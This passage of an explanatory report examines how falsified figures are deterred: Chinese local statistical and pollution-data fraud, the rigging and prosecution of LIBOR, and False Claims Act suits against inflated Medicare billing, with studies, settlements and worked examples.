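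Officials themselves have more to fear from the Communist Party, which controls their careers. *Statistical manipulation gets stricter supervision* (Yang, 2024) reported that the party added statistical fraud to its list of disciplinary offences in December 2023. Asia Business Daily's *Manipulation is the Worst Statistical Corruption* gives the range of penalties. A separate rule on naming dishonest firms took effect on 1 December 2026, Wang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua.

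| Who faces the sanction | Sanction | Earlier rule |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that supplies false data or obstructs an investigation | Fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) | Up to 50,000 yuan |
| The same firm, in a serious case | Fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $74,000) | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |
| A firm guilty of serious statistical dishonesty | Public naming for one to three years | One year |
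| A party member responsible for statistical fraud | From a warning to expulsion from the party | Not listed as a separate offence |

The fines give a firm only a modest reason to resist pressure from its county government, which may control its permits, land and subsidies. Expulsion from the party is a far more serious threat to an official, but only if somebody discovers the fraud. The amended law makes local governments responsible for investigating and punishing fraud, so a government that benefits from inflated figures may have to investigate itself. American school districts often had the same conflict of interest.

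The rules also let some old fraud go unpunished. The Chongqing Bureau of Statistics (2025) tells its inspectors not to impose an administrative penalty if a violation has gone undiscovered for two years. It also exempts minor, harmless violations that the offender corrects promptly. These exemptions apply to penalties under the Statistics Law, so the party could still discipline an official for older conduct.

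### Who calculates the figure

In early 2020, China introduced unified accounting of regional GDP. The national statistics bureau now leads the calculation of each province's GDP, and the province no longer produces its own total, so a governor can't simply inflate the figure at the final stage. The new method is also meant to make the provincial totals consistent with the national one.

That consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because the method is designed to produce it. The provinces' combined GDP used to exceed the national figure, which was a visible sign that somebody was exaggerating. If counties now submit false data and the bureau fails to correct them, the totals can still match.

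The bureau has therefore also tried to collect raw data directly from businesses. In 2025, 2.08 million firms and other units reported to it online, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' accounts for that year. County offices cannot alter these reports on their way to Beijing. From 2025, the tax authorities also shared data on value-added tax refunds with the bureau, according to the bureau's newspaper, China Information News (2026). Tax data could help the bureau make the kind of comparison that Chen and colleagues made from outside.

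Direct reporting works only if firms report honestly. In November 2026, Xinhua (2026) reported that an investigation into Qing county, in the northern city of Cangzhou, had found that county authorities told e-commerce firms to exaggerate the sales they reported and fabricated payment records to support the claims. Inspectors checked five of the larger firms and found that four had submitted false reports. The online sales figure for the first eight months of 2026 was wrong by a factor of more than three.

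### What the enforcement figures count

The national bureau inspected seven provinces and three central departments in 2024, according to China Information News (2025), and six provinces and six departments in 2025. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level regions, so at that rate the bureau would inspect each one about once every five years. Some inspections also cover cities and counties, and provinces run their own checks. Beijing, for example, inspected 12 districts and 10 city departments in three years.

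In its accounts for 2025, the bureau gave itself 98 points out of 100 for the programme that funds its anti-fraud work, staff training and a data archive. None of the measures was an estimate of how much false data remained. Inspecting enough places earned 7 points, and handling reports of illegal conduct earned 6. Another 30 were for visitors to the bureau's laboratory for detailed data, which received 969 people against a target of 100. The bureau handled every report of illegal conduct it received, but that doesn't show how many reports were justified or what happened to the officials involved.

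The party's discipline authorities punished 983,000 people in 2025, up from 889,000 the year before, according to Newsgd's *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*. These totals cover offences of every kind, and the increase could come entirely from bribery cases, so they don't show whether more people were punished for falsifying statistics.

The authorities publicise individual cases. State television exposed statistical fraud involving Sun Shutao, the former party secretary of the coastal city of Weihai, and officials elsewhere had to watch the programme. The Bureau of Statistics in Tumxuk, a city in Xinjiang, reports that the party's personnel office consults it under a "one-vote veto" for fraud, and that it gave its opinion on individuals 56 times in 2025. Such a veto could deter officials better than a fine, since the reward for reporting false growth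 is often promotion. But a clean opinion may mean only that nobody has checked the official's figures.

### The false figures of 2024 to 2026

Several cases that came to light in 2026 involved conduct that took place after the party made statistical fraud a disciplinary offence. *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) reports that Nanning, a regional capital in the south, inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan (about $417 million). The city charged state-owned companies for 15 plots of land that it had originally given them for free. It recorded the payments as revenue, then returned the money to the companies as compensation for land. It used one plot in 18 such transactions.

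Suning, another county under Cangzhou, had to attract investors from other provinces. Just before its assessments, it asked local firms to take on outside shareholders with tiny stakes. Some of these shareholders paid only 1,000 yuan, about $150, for 0.02% of a company. Suning claimed 17 false investment projects in this way between 2025 and August 2026.

Xinhua blamed Cangzhou for setting excessive growth targets, ranking its counties frequently and failing to verify their results. It described a similar pattern at the state postal company in Heilongjiang province, where managers ranked branches monthly or even daily, and the branches inflated their revenue from international deliveries by 87.7 million yuan. The branches gave customers discounts disguised as agency fees but recorded the full price as income.

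These cases prove that the threat of discipline did not stop everyone, but a count of discovered cases can't show whether fraud became more or less common. Officials may have switched from falsifying GDP, which Beijing now watches closely, to falsifying figures for online sales, investment projects and land revenue. But the cases are not a fair sample of all falsification, because a party body that polices pointless bureaucracy chose some of them. The body's November notice named the places and the state company but no individual officials, and it mentioned no punishments. Officials reading it would learn that investigators had uncovered the fraud, but not what happened to those responsible.

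### Pollution readings straight from the monitor

Air quality offers a better test because researchers know when the reporting system changed. Until about 2012, cities reported their own counts of "Blue Sky Days", when pollution stayed below a set limit. Ghanem and Zhang (2014) found suspicious bunching of readings around that limit, according to conference slides on *Strategic Capture of Monitors*. From 2013, the government built a network of about 1,500 automated stations across 367 cities.

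*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, before and after cities automated their monitoring. Actual pollution should not jump on the day a city makes the switch, so if the reported level jumps, the earlier reports were probably too low. The researchers made 654 such comparisons across cities that switched on different dates, and found an immediate and lasting rise of 35%.

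If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had understated pollution by about a quarter on average. A city with a true level of 135 would have reported 100. Worn or badly placed equipment could explain some of the difference. But Greenstone and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper that under-reporting was greater where the true level was higher. Officials in those cities had more to hide. Under-reporting was also greater in poorer cities, which may have had both worse equipment and stronger pressure to put industry first.

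After automation made the air quality readings more accurate, online searches for face masks and air filters rose. This suggests that residents had been buying too little protection because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

Officials could still tamper with the air before it reached the sensor. In Xi'an, environmental officials went to prison in 2017 after staff stuffed cotton gauze into monitoring equipment. In 2018, a court convicted 16 people of interfering with stations in Linfen, a heavily polluted city in Shanxi, and sentenced the former head of its environmental bureau to two years in prison. These cases show that automation had not removed the motive to cheat. Physical tampering is riskier than changing a number in an office, however, because it leaves evidence and may require several accomplices.

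The companies that run the stations are another weak point. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman and colleagues, 2026) studied a reform that assigned outside monitors to local areas, and found that local authorities built business ties with the assigned company through procurement deals. After those deals, reported pollution fell, and so did enforcement against nearby polluters. The timing suggests that the companies became lenient in return for the deals, although cleaner air could also produce both changes. A monitor that can win other contracts from the government it is watching is less independent than the centrally paid auditors in Gujarat, even if somebody else assigns it.

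### Who checks Beijing?

Discipline may now work because officials, who once had much to gain from reporting false growth and little to lose, can now lose a promotion or party membership. Central inspectors also have less reason than county officials to protect a county's figures. This may well have reduced crude exaggeration of GDP, but China has published nothing like the repeated accuracy checks that inspectors made of police records in England and Wales.

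The sceptical view is that Beijing punishes false reporting but keeps the pressure that produces it. Wells Fargo and the Department of Veterans Affairs both dropped the targets behind their scandals. Beijing has a reason to keep its own. Guojun He argues in VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020) that incentives can make local governments perform better as well as tempt them to cheat. Beijing has instead told officials to adopt a "correct view of political performance", while Xinhua blames lower levels of government for making targets excessive. Cangzhou did set its own unrealistic goals, but a city will find it hard to ignore growth when the national government still announces a growth target every year.

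Central control also reduces local officials' influence over the national figure, but it doesn't make the figure independent of politics. The National Bureau of Statistics (2026) reported that the economy grew by 5.0% in 2025, in line with the official target of around 5%. The government can also raise spending to reach a target, so hitting it is not evidence of falsification. But outsiders can't inspect the company reports and corrections behind the figure.

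The bureau does face scrutiny from above, but it comes from the party, which also sets the growth target. Party inspectors spent three months at the bureau in 2024 and raised, among other problems, the gap between national statistics and people's own experience of the economy. The bureau's published response to this included more press briefings, popular books on statistics and an AI news presenter, according to China Information News. Better explanations would help if the public had misunderstood accurate figures, but they can't show whether the figures are accurate.

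Independent economists could repeat the tax comparison for the years since 2020 if they can get the data, much of which comes from the central government. Fortune (2024) reported that after youth unemployment reached a record high in June 2023, the government stopped publishing the rate for six months.

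## Did prosecution or a new benchmark end the rigging of LIBOR?

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a set of interest rates based on what large banks said it would cost them to borrow. The banks could profit from the rates they submitted, much as Chinese officials could gain from the growth they reported. Regulators fined nine banks nearly $9 billion for rigging LIBOR. British courts convicted nine people over LIBOR and its euro equivalent, but had overturned eight of the convictions by October 2026. The best study of the timing suggests that the rigging faded before the first of these fines and trials, around the time investigators began to take it seriously.

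### An average of opinions

The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, ran LIBOR. Each working day, shortly after 11 am, every bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks in a given currency for a given period, from overnight to a year. The panels for the major currencies had 16 banks. The association's agent dropped the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the other eight. By 2012, payments on contracts worth more than $300 trillion depended on the result.

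Many of these contracts were swaps, in which one party pays a fixed interest rate on an agreed sum and the other pays LIBOR. Traders measure small changes in rates in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Suppose a trader is about to receive three-month LIBOR on $10 billion, and persuades the colleague who submits the bank's rate to raise it by 2 basis points. If the bank is among the middle eight both before and after the change, the average rises by 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 basis points. Over three months, that is worth

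$10 billion × 0.0025% × ¼ = $62,500.

The other party to the swap loses the same amount. Dropping the extreme answers protects only partly against this. If the higher answer puts the bank in the top four, its figure no longer counts, but another bank's high figure moves into the middle eight.

The UK Supreme Court's *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025) describes an example from November 2005. Matthew Connolly, who supervised traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, told the bank's submitter in London that they would prefer a higher one-month rate because they were due to receive it on about $15 billion. The submitter had been leaning towards 4.29% but entered 4.295%. The other seven banks in the middle eight had all submitted 4.29%, so LIBOR was set at 4.29063%. The increase was worth only about $7,800 for the month on $15 billion, but a trader could make a similar request whenever a large payment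 was due.

It was hard to say that 4.295% was wrong. Different lenders might offer a bank different rates at the same moment, and in a quiet market there might be no offers at all. The submitter had to form an opinion from recent loans, prices in related markets and brokers' predictions, and on most days could have defended several different rates.

### Profit and appearances

Traders' requests could push LIBOR up or down, depending on their positions that day. During the 2008 financial crisis, some banks also understated their borrowing costs to look safer, a practice known as lowballing. Each bank's answer was public, and a high one suggested that other lenders thought the bank might fail.

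Lowballing always pushed the rate down, so outsiders could look for it by comparing LIBOR with other measures of what banks paid to borrow. The Wall Street Journal warned of lowballing in 2008. Traders' requests were much harder to spot, because nobody outside the bank knew whether it would profit from a higher or a lower rate. Deutsche Bank calculated that in September 2008 it stood to gain or lose up to €68 million for each basis point that LIBOR moved.

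### Were the fines bigger than the gains?

Barclays was the first bank to settle, in June 2012. By August 2017, Deutsche Bank had paid $3.5 billion, UBS $1.5 billion, and Royal Bank of Scotland and Rabobank $1.1 billion each, according to *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement* (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2018). The other five banks, including Barclays, had paid $1.7 billion between them.

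Gandhi and colleagues also estimated that, between 2001 and 2010, the five most heavily penalised banks added about $4.2 billion to their stock market value through their own attempts to move LIBOR. Other banks' attempts happened to add about another $11 billion. These are rough figures, inferred from how each bank's shares responded to changes in the rate.

The five largest fines add up to $7.8 billion, a little under twice what the five banks gained from their own attempts. By Becker's reasoning, the fines alone would have deterred a bank that foresaw both amounts only if it thought its chance of being caught was above about 50%. Few bankers can have thought the risk was that high. There were no set penalties, banks did not have to submit records of actual loans, and the British Bankers' Association could only report inaccuracies to the authorities. Lawsuits and lost reputation also cost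 the banks money, but shareholders bore most of that loss, while the traders who made the requests could earn bonuses on their profits.

### Shading an opinion, or lying?

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud in Britain, charged 20 people between 2013 and 2019. Two pleaded guilty, juries convicted seven, and the other 11 were acquitted. The charges concerned rates submitted to help traders, and some involved Euribor, a similar benchmark for loans in euros.

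Tom Hayes, who had traded in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup, was the first to face trial. Facing possible extradition to the United States, he agreed to plead guilty and cooperate, but later changed his mind. In 2015 a jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to 14 years, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. Another jury then acquitted all six brokers accused of conspiring with him.

No law specifically banned rigging a benchmark when Hayes made his requests, so the SFO charged him with conspiracy to defraud. It had to prove that he had agreed with others to submit false or misleading rates. Hayes admitted asking submitters for figures that would help his trades, but said he had only wanted them to choose from the range of rates at which the bank could borrow.

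Suppose a submitter believes the bank could borrow at anything from 4.28% to 4.30%, and picks 4.30% to please a trader. The judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, an answer was not genuine if the submitter had taken any account of the bank's commercial interests. Hayes had admitted seeking a commercial advantage, so the jury had little choice but to find that the rates were false.

In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the judge had been wrong. It held that a submission was an opinion, and was false only if the submitter did not hold that opinion. The trader's request might be good evidence that the submitter didn't believe the figure, but that was for the jury to decide. The court quashed the convictions of Hayes and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader whose jury had received similar instructions. The Court of Appeal had rejected the argument in five earlier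 decisions.

The court did not declare either man innocent, and it found "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted them. But the SFO decided that retrials would not be in the public interest, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, lifted Palombo's ban from the industry and dropped its case against Hayes. By then Hayes had spent five and a half years in prison, according to *Supreme Court quashes City traders' fraud convictions*, published by the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice.

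An American appeal court had already reversed the 2018 convictions of Connolly and a colleague, Gavin Black, in January 2022, because prosecutors had not proved that Deutsche Bank's submissions were false. The United States then dropped its charges against Hayes, and the CCRC sent his case back to the British courts. In 2017 the same American court had overturned the convictions of two former Rabobank traders because testimony that British regulators had forced them to give had tainted the evidence. ArentFox Schiff's *The End of LIBOR* lists a case against two French citizens among those dismissed on procedural grounds.

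Most of the remaining British convictions were overturned in October 2026. The table draws on the Supreme Court's judgment, CCRC (2026) and Harris-Davison (2026), in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*.

| Defendant | Employer and benchmark | Sentence | Conviction quashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Hayes | UBS and Citigroup, yen LIBOR | 14 years, reduced to 11 | July 2025 |
| Carlo Palombo | Barclays, Euribor | 4 years | July 2025 |
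| Jay Merchant, Jonathan Mathew and Alex Pabon | Barclays, dollar LIBOR | From 2 to 6½ years | 7 October 2026 |
| Philippe Moryoussef | Barclays, Euribor | 8 years | 7 October 2026 |
| Colin Bermingham | Barclays, Euribor | 5 years | 7 October 2026 |
| Christian Bittar | Deutsche Bank, Euribor | 5 years | 9 October 2026 |

The SFO did not oppose the appeals of the five Barclays men (ABC News, *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*, 2026), but it had opposed Bittar's appeal (Harris-Davison, *Former City traders' fraud convictions overturned*, 2026). Bittar had pleaded guilty, so no judge had misdirected a jury in his case, but he argued that his plea rested on a mistaken view of the law. The court said it would give its reasons later. The ninth conviction is that of a former Barclays employee who pleaded guilty in the dollar LIBOR case.

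Hayes and Palombo say that prosecutors punished normal commercial practice to appease public anger at the banks. The practice may well have been common, but it still did harm, since every gain was a loss for someone on the other side of a contract. The stronger complaint is that the law was unclear. If British judges needed ten years to settle what made a submission dishonest, a trader in 2006 could hardly have known exactly which submissions would count as dishonest.

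In 2012, Parliament created a specific offence of knowingly or recklessly making a false or misleading statement for use in setting a benchmark. This offence gives clearer warning than conspiracy to defraud. But if the statement is an opinion, a jury may still have to decide whether the banker believed it.

### Rigging faded before the first fine

Gandhi and colleagues looked for signs of rigging in the banks' daily submissions from 2001 to 2012. They first used share prices to estimate whether each bank stood to gain from a higher or a lower LIBOR. If a bank's shares tended to rise when LIBOR rose, after allowing for other influences, the bank probably stood to gain from a higher rate. They then checked whether the bank's submissions over the following month were skewed in the direction that would benefit it, after adjusting for its size and default risk.

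Over the whole period, banks' LIBOR submissions followed their financial interests. When a bank's estimated stake in a higher LIBOR rose by one standard deviation, its submissions rose by about 0.07 basis points. The link was strongest for three-month dollar LIBOR, the rate behind more than half of all interest rate swaps, and was stronger at the five banks that regulators later punished most. Gandhi and colleagues found the link in data up to the end of 2010, but found no link in 2011 and 2012, even at banks that regulators never punished.

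The decline began around the end of 2010, so it can't have been caused by the first settlement in June 2012, the first changes to LIBOR's rules in 2013 or Hayes's conviction in 2015. Press allegations in 2008 had not been enough to end the practice either. But the investigations intensified in 2010 and 2011, and the Wall Street Journal reported on them in March 2011. Traders had often made their requests in writing, so an investigator who obtained their messages could read what they had asked for. The Phoenix schedulers had left much less evidence, because their patients stated their desired dates aloud.

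This looks like general deterrence, since the unpunished banks changed too. By contrast, a 2003 settlement over biased stock recommendations improved conduct only at the penalised banks, according to research cited by Gandhi and colleagues. The LIBOR investigations may have worked because every bank on the panel could imagine being next. The prospect of fines had an effect before the fines themselves, but that doesn't mean fines were useless, because the investigations would probably have frightened fewer people if nobody had expected penalties to follow.

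The evidence has several weaknesses. Gandhi and colleagues had less than two years of data after 2010, and no comparable benchmark that had escaped investigation. Banks' answers were also more spread out after 2009, which could make a small nudge harder to detect. Other changes after the financial crisis may have contributed, such as tighter supervision of traders within banks. The study also treats any tilt towards a bank's interests as manipulation, but under the Supreme Court's ruling a figure is false only if the submitter didn't believe it. An average shift of 0.07 basis points could easily fall within the range of honest opinion.

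The before-and-after comparison doesn't cover lowballing, which may have lasted longer. The consultancy Fideres estimated that banks understated their rates by more during the 2008 crisis but for longer during the later eurozone crisis. It found little or no understatement after investigations had begun and regulators had imposed fines. But banks also had less reason to hide their borrowing costs once that crisis eased.

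### Rates made from real loans

The rule changes of 2013 kept LIBOR but made it harder to rig. A new administrator took over from the British Bankers' Association, and each bank had to name a person responsible for its submissions and keep records for auditors. The administrator waited three months before publishing each bank's submissions. This delay removed much of the reason to submit falsely low rates, because investors could no longer use submissions to judge a bank's current health.

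However, banks by then made few of the unsecured loans that LIBOR was supposed to price, so even honest submitters often had few actual loans on which to base their rates. Regulators decided to replace LIBOR. The main successor for dollars is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, or SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published since 2018. It covers overnight loans backed by US government debt, worth more than $1 trillion a day. The New York Fed ranks these loans by interest rate and takes the rate at the midpoint of the total amount lent. Britain uses SONIA, which the Bank of England calculates from overnight loans in sterling. Banks stopped submitting rates for dollar LIBOR in June 2023. Euribor is still published, in a reformed version that relies more on transactions.

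SOFR removes the opportunity that LIBOR gave traders, because it does not depend on banks' opinions. As with central marking of New York's exams, nobody now has to prove that a judgement was dishonest. A bank that wanted to move SOFR would have to borrow or lend real money at an unusual rate. Even $10 billion of such loans would be at most 1% of the day's total. They would move the midpoint only slightly along the ranking, often to another loan at the same rate, and the New York Fed rounds the result to a whole basis point.

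Successfully rigging SOFR would also earn much less than rigging LIBOR did. A single day's LIBOR set the interest for all three months of a typical contract, so raising it by one basis point that day was worth $250,000 on $10 billion. Many SOFR contracts instead use an average of the daily rates over the period, so raising SOFR by one basis point for one day out of 90 would bring in about $2,800 on the same amount.

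A benchmark based on real transactions can still be rigged. Traders at several large banks manipulated currency benchmarks that were based largely on actual trades by coordinating their orders during the short window in which the rate was set. The fines came to about $10 billion, more than for LIBOR. SOFR is harder to rig because it covers a whole day's lending in an enormous market. But some borrowers want to know their interest payments in advance, so they use a version of SOFR derived from futures prices. Regulators therefore have to watch the futures market as well.

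SOFR also differs from LIBOR because government debt backs the loans it measures. It therefore barely reflects whether lenders trust the banks, and it may stay low when banks' own borrowing costs rise. Some lenders wanted a replacement that would rise with those costs, as LIBOR was meant to. To calculate one from transactions, an administrator would need plenty of unsecured loans between banks, and LIBOR had come to depend on opinion because such loans were scarce.

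## Do False Claims Act suits reduce inflated Medicare billing?

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays hospitals and insurers according to what they report about their patients. It can rarely check those reports against the patients themselves, and it seldom has evidence like the traders' written requests that LIBOR investigators could read. The False Claims Act deals with this by paying insiders to come forward. The leading study estimates that four groups of lawsuits saved Medicare almost $19 billion, but more than 90% of that comes from a single episode, which a change in Medicare's own rules did much to end.

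### Paying the informer

Congress passed the Act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to, can owe the government three times its loss. They also face a penalty for each false claim. The 1986 amendments set this penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, and adjustments for inflation have since raised it.

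When a company submits many small claims, the penalties can far exceed the damages. Miller & Chevalier's *Janssen's Appeal of $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Verdict Raises Constitutional Questions* (2025) describes a judgment against the drug company Janssen that included $360 million in triple damages and more than $1.2 billion in penalties. The government's loss was therefore about $120 million, and Janssen owed roughly 13 times that amount in total.

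A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf, which is called a qui tam suit. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling, describes the procedure. The whistleblower files in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join. If it declines, the whistleblower may continue alone. A successful whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department joined and 25% to 30% if it did not.

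Triple damages alone would not deter a company that expected not to be caught. A company that gains G from false claims and pays 3G if caught breaks even on average when its chance of being caught is one in three. The rewards for whistleblowers are meant to raise that chance.

### Making patients look sicker

Traditional Medicare pays a hospital a fixed price for each stay, based mainly on the diagnosis. This gives hospitals a reason to keep costs down, but also to upcode, which means billing for a more serious diagnosis or costlier service than the patient's case supports. For example, surgeons can safely perform kyphoplasty, an operation that repairs fractured vertebrae, without keeping the patient overnight. Medicare paid $500 to $2,000 for it as an outpatient procedure, but $6,000 to $11,000 if the hospital admitted the patient.

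In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, private insurers provide the coverage, and Medicare pays them a monthly amount for each member and pays more for sicker members, as Sidley's *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement* (2026) explains. The adjustment depends on a risk score calculated from the member's age, diagnoses and other characteristics.

Suppose Medicare pays an insurer $1,000 a month for a member with a score of 1.0. The insurer reports an extra diagnosis that adds 0.3 to the score, so the payment becomes

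$1,000 × 1.3 = $1,300 a month,

or $3,600 more a year. Adding the same diagnosis for 10,000 members would bring in $36 million a year. If the members really have the condition, the extra money is what the system intends. If they don't, the insurer receives it without having any extra illness to treat.

Doctors can also profit from added diagnoses. WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* (2026) describes contracts that gave medical groups a percentage of what Medicare paid the insurer, so each added diagnosis raised the group's income.

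### An estimate of $18.9 billion

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) examines four kinds of billing in traditional Medicare that whistleblowers had challenged in lawsuits. Hundreds of hospitals and other defendants paid $1.9 billion to settle the suits.

To calculate the savings, Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued, using a synthetic control. This is a weighted mix of other spending that followed the same path as the suspect spending before the lawsuit. Fraudulent billing often grows so fast that no other spending matches it in the same years. Leder-Luis therefore shifted the other spending forwards or backwards in time until its growth lined up with that of the suspect spending, then chose the weights that gave the closest match.

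If monthly spending in the mix rises to $60 million after the lawsuit while actual spending is $35 million, the estimated saving for that month is $25 million. Leder-Luis added up these monthly savings over five years, discounted later savings by 10% a year, and subtracted any increase in spending on substitute treatments.

| Billing that whistleblowers challenged | Settlements | Estimated savings | Savings per dollar of settlement |
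|---|---|---|---|
| Extra payments for unusually expensive hospital patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion | $18.92 |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Kyphoplasty with an unnecessary hospital stay | $214 million | $281 million | $1.31 |
| Other unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.2 billion | $7.09 |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion | About $10 |

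Leder-Luis calls these savings specific deterrence because they concern the type of billing in the lawsuit. Except in the case of hospital admissions, however, the savings include changes by hospitals and doctors who had not been sued, so much of the effect is general deterrence as earlier sections use the term.

In the kyphoplasty case, spending on short hospital stays fell by $539 million, but outpatient spending on spinal procedures rose by $258 million, so the first figure alone overstates the savings. The evidence is also weaker than for the other hospital cases, because when Leder-Luis applied the method to 30 kinds of short stay that no lawsuit had targeted, four showed an equal or larger fall. Spending on Botox rose slightly, perhaps because regulators approved it for migraine about two months after the manufacturer settled claims that it had illegally promoted the drug for headaches.

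### The loophole behind most of the savings

The $17.5 billion comes from "outlier payments", which compensate hospitals for exceptionally expensive patients. *Turbocharging Profits?* (Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny, 2024) explains how hospitals exploited these payments. Medicare paid 80% of a patient's cost above a threshold, which was the normal payment plus a deductible. It estimated that cost by multiplying the hospital's list price by a ratio of costs to prices that was often three or four years old.

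Suppose the normal payment is $10,000 and the deductible $20,000, which makes the threshold $30,000. A patient costs $25,000 to treat and the list price is $50,000. With a ratio of 0.5, Medicare correctly estimates the cost at $25,000 and pays nothing extra. The hospital then doubles its list prices. Medicare applies the old ratio to the new price of $100,000, estimates a cost of $50,000 and pays an extra

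0.8 × ($50,000 − $30,000) = $16,000.

The government called this fraud. Hospitals replied that Medicare had written a bad rule, and they had a point, since the higher list prices were real. Tenet, a large hospital chain, paid $788 million in 2006 without admitting guilt.

A whistleblower sued Tenet in November 2002. In August and October 2003, Medicare began to use more recent accounts and gave itself the power to recalculate payments afterwards. Gupta and colleagues write that these changes "ended this era of gaming". Outlier payments dropped suddenly in 2004, and the first settlement came only in December of that year.

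Fear of liability may have led some hospitals to stop inflating their bills earlier, and the lawsuit may have hastened the new rules. But a financial analyst had already drawn attention to Tenet's outlier payments in October 2002, and Medicare knew that total payments were above its target and had tripled the deductible in four years to bring them down. Medicare would probably have found the loophole eventually, so the full $17.5 billion can't be credited to the lawsuit.

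The estimate also assumes that outlier payments would have kept rising for five more years. When Leder-Luis assumed instead that spending in all four cases would have stayed flat, the estimated total saving fell to $5.6 billion. Other methods gave $13.7 billion and $27.6 billion. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues conservatively estimated that hospitals that exploited the loophole received $3 billion in excess payments between 1998 and 2003.

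The three cases other than the outlier saved about $1.5 billion and settled for just under $1 billion in total. That is still a good return, since Leder-Luis estimates that all health care whistleblower suits cost the federal government at most $108.5 million in 2018.

### Large hospitals and small ambulance firms

Generalising from these cases is risky because Leder-Luis chose the largest settlements that could be traced in Medicare's data. Together they made up about 7% of the money from health care whistleblower suits. Nearly two-thirds of such suits recovered nothing, and half of the successful ones brought in $1.5 million or less, so little that a hospital executive may never hear of them.

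Later research strengthens the evidence on hospitals. *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement* (Howard and Leder-Luis, 2026) examined suits against hospitals accused of admitting too many patients from their emergency departments. Admission rates at these hospitals fell by 3.6 percentage points compared with hospitals that had not faced such suits, and death rates did not rise. The estimated saving was $1.3 billion over five years, about 2.7 times the $476 million in settlements reported in Leder-Luis's conference slides, *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (2026).

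Eliason (2025) and four co-authors, including Leder-Luis, found that civil suits had no detectable effect on Medicare payments for ambulance rides to dialysis. From the early 2000s, firms billed for these rides although many patients could have travelled safely by other means. Some firms paid patients to ride. The researchers compared districts and states that acted against the practice at different times. Criminal cases reduced payments by about 20%. A rule that a doctor had to confirm the medical need before Medicare paid reduced them by 68%, with no sign of harm to patients.

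The authorities had pursued only about 100 of more than 3,000 firms, and many firms owned little besides an ambulance. A court can order such a firm to pay three times what it stole, but the owner can close it and open another. A hospital chain, by contrast, has buildings to lose and intends to stay in business. Leder-Luis concludes that lawsuits are suited to large organisations, while Medicare should block payments to small fraudulent ones before they are made. Leder-Luis now helps run a White House anti-fraud task force that uses both methods, but published the research on hospitals and ambulances before the 2026 talk.

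### Do bigger rewards bring better cases?

Critics of whistleblower rewards fear they encourage employees to file weak cases and hope for a settlement. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested this with more than 5,000 suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeal-court decisions had raised whistleblowers' expected gains, each only within that court's jurisdiction. The researchers compared those areas with the rest of the country before and after each decision.

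The number of suits rose by 6.9%. The proportion ending in a settlement rose by 3%, and the proportion the Justice Department joined rose by 3.2%. If all the extra suits had been worthless, the proportion ending in a settlement should have fallen. The department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that the information was more valuable. Whistleblowers were no less likely to raise the problem inside the company first.

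This is good evidence that worthless suits did not surge, but the settlements are harder to interpret because some of the court decisions raised the damages or penalties companies faced, and a company with more to lose may settle even a weak case. The study also did not measure whether companies committed less fraud.

More than a third of the employees who blew the whistle said they had lost their jobs for it, and only 21% reported no retaliation. On average, though, the rewards seem to outweigh the lost income. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers' incomes fell by up to $6,500 a year in the long term, while their expected reward was about $140,000. They inferred income from the neighbourhoods where people lived, so the loss is approximate. Rewards also vary widely, because most suits recover nothing and so pay the whistleblower nothing. Congress has since created a similar reward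 scheme for securities fraud.

### The settlements over risk scores

None of these studies covers Medicare Advantage, where much of the recent enforcement has taken place. The table lists some of the main settlements over risk scores.

| Date | Who settled | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cigna, an insurer | $172 million |
| December 2024 | Independent Health, an insurer, and the head of its analytics company | Up to $100 million |
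| January 2026 | Five affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, an insurer and hospital group | $556 million |
| August 2026 | Complete Health, which manages medical groups | About $14 million |
| August 2026 | The Villages Health, a medical group serving a Florida retirement community | $541.5 million |
| October 2026 | Independence Blue Cross, an insurer | $22.5 million |

Kaiser's $556 million settlement was the largest of its kind, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million*. The government alleged that Kaiser gave doctors and facilities targets for adding diagnoses, tied bonuses to the results and singled out those who fell short (Tega Cay Sun, *Kaiser Permanente Agrees to Pay $556 Million to Settle Medicare False Claims*, 2026). Branch employees at Wells Fargo had faced similar pressure. Two former Kaiser employees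 shared about $95 million, or 17% of the settlement.

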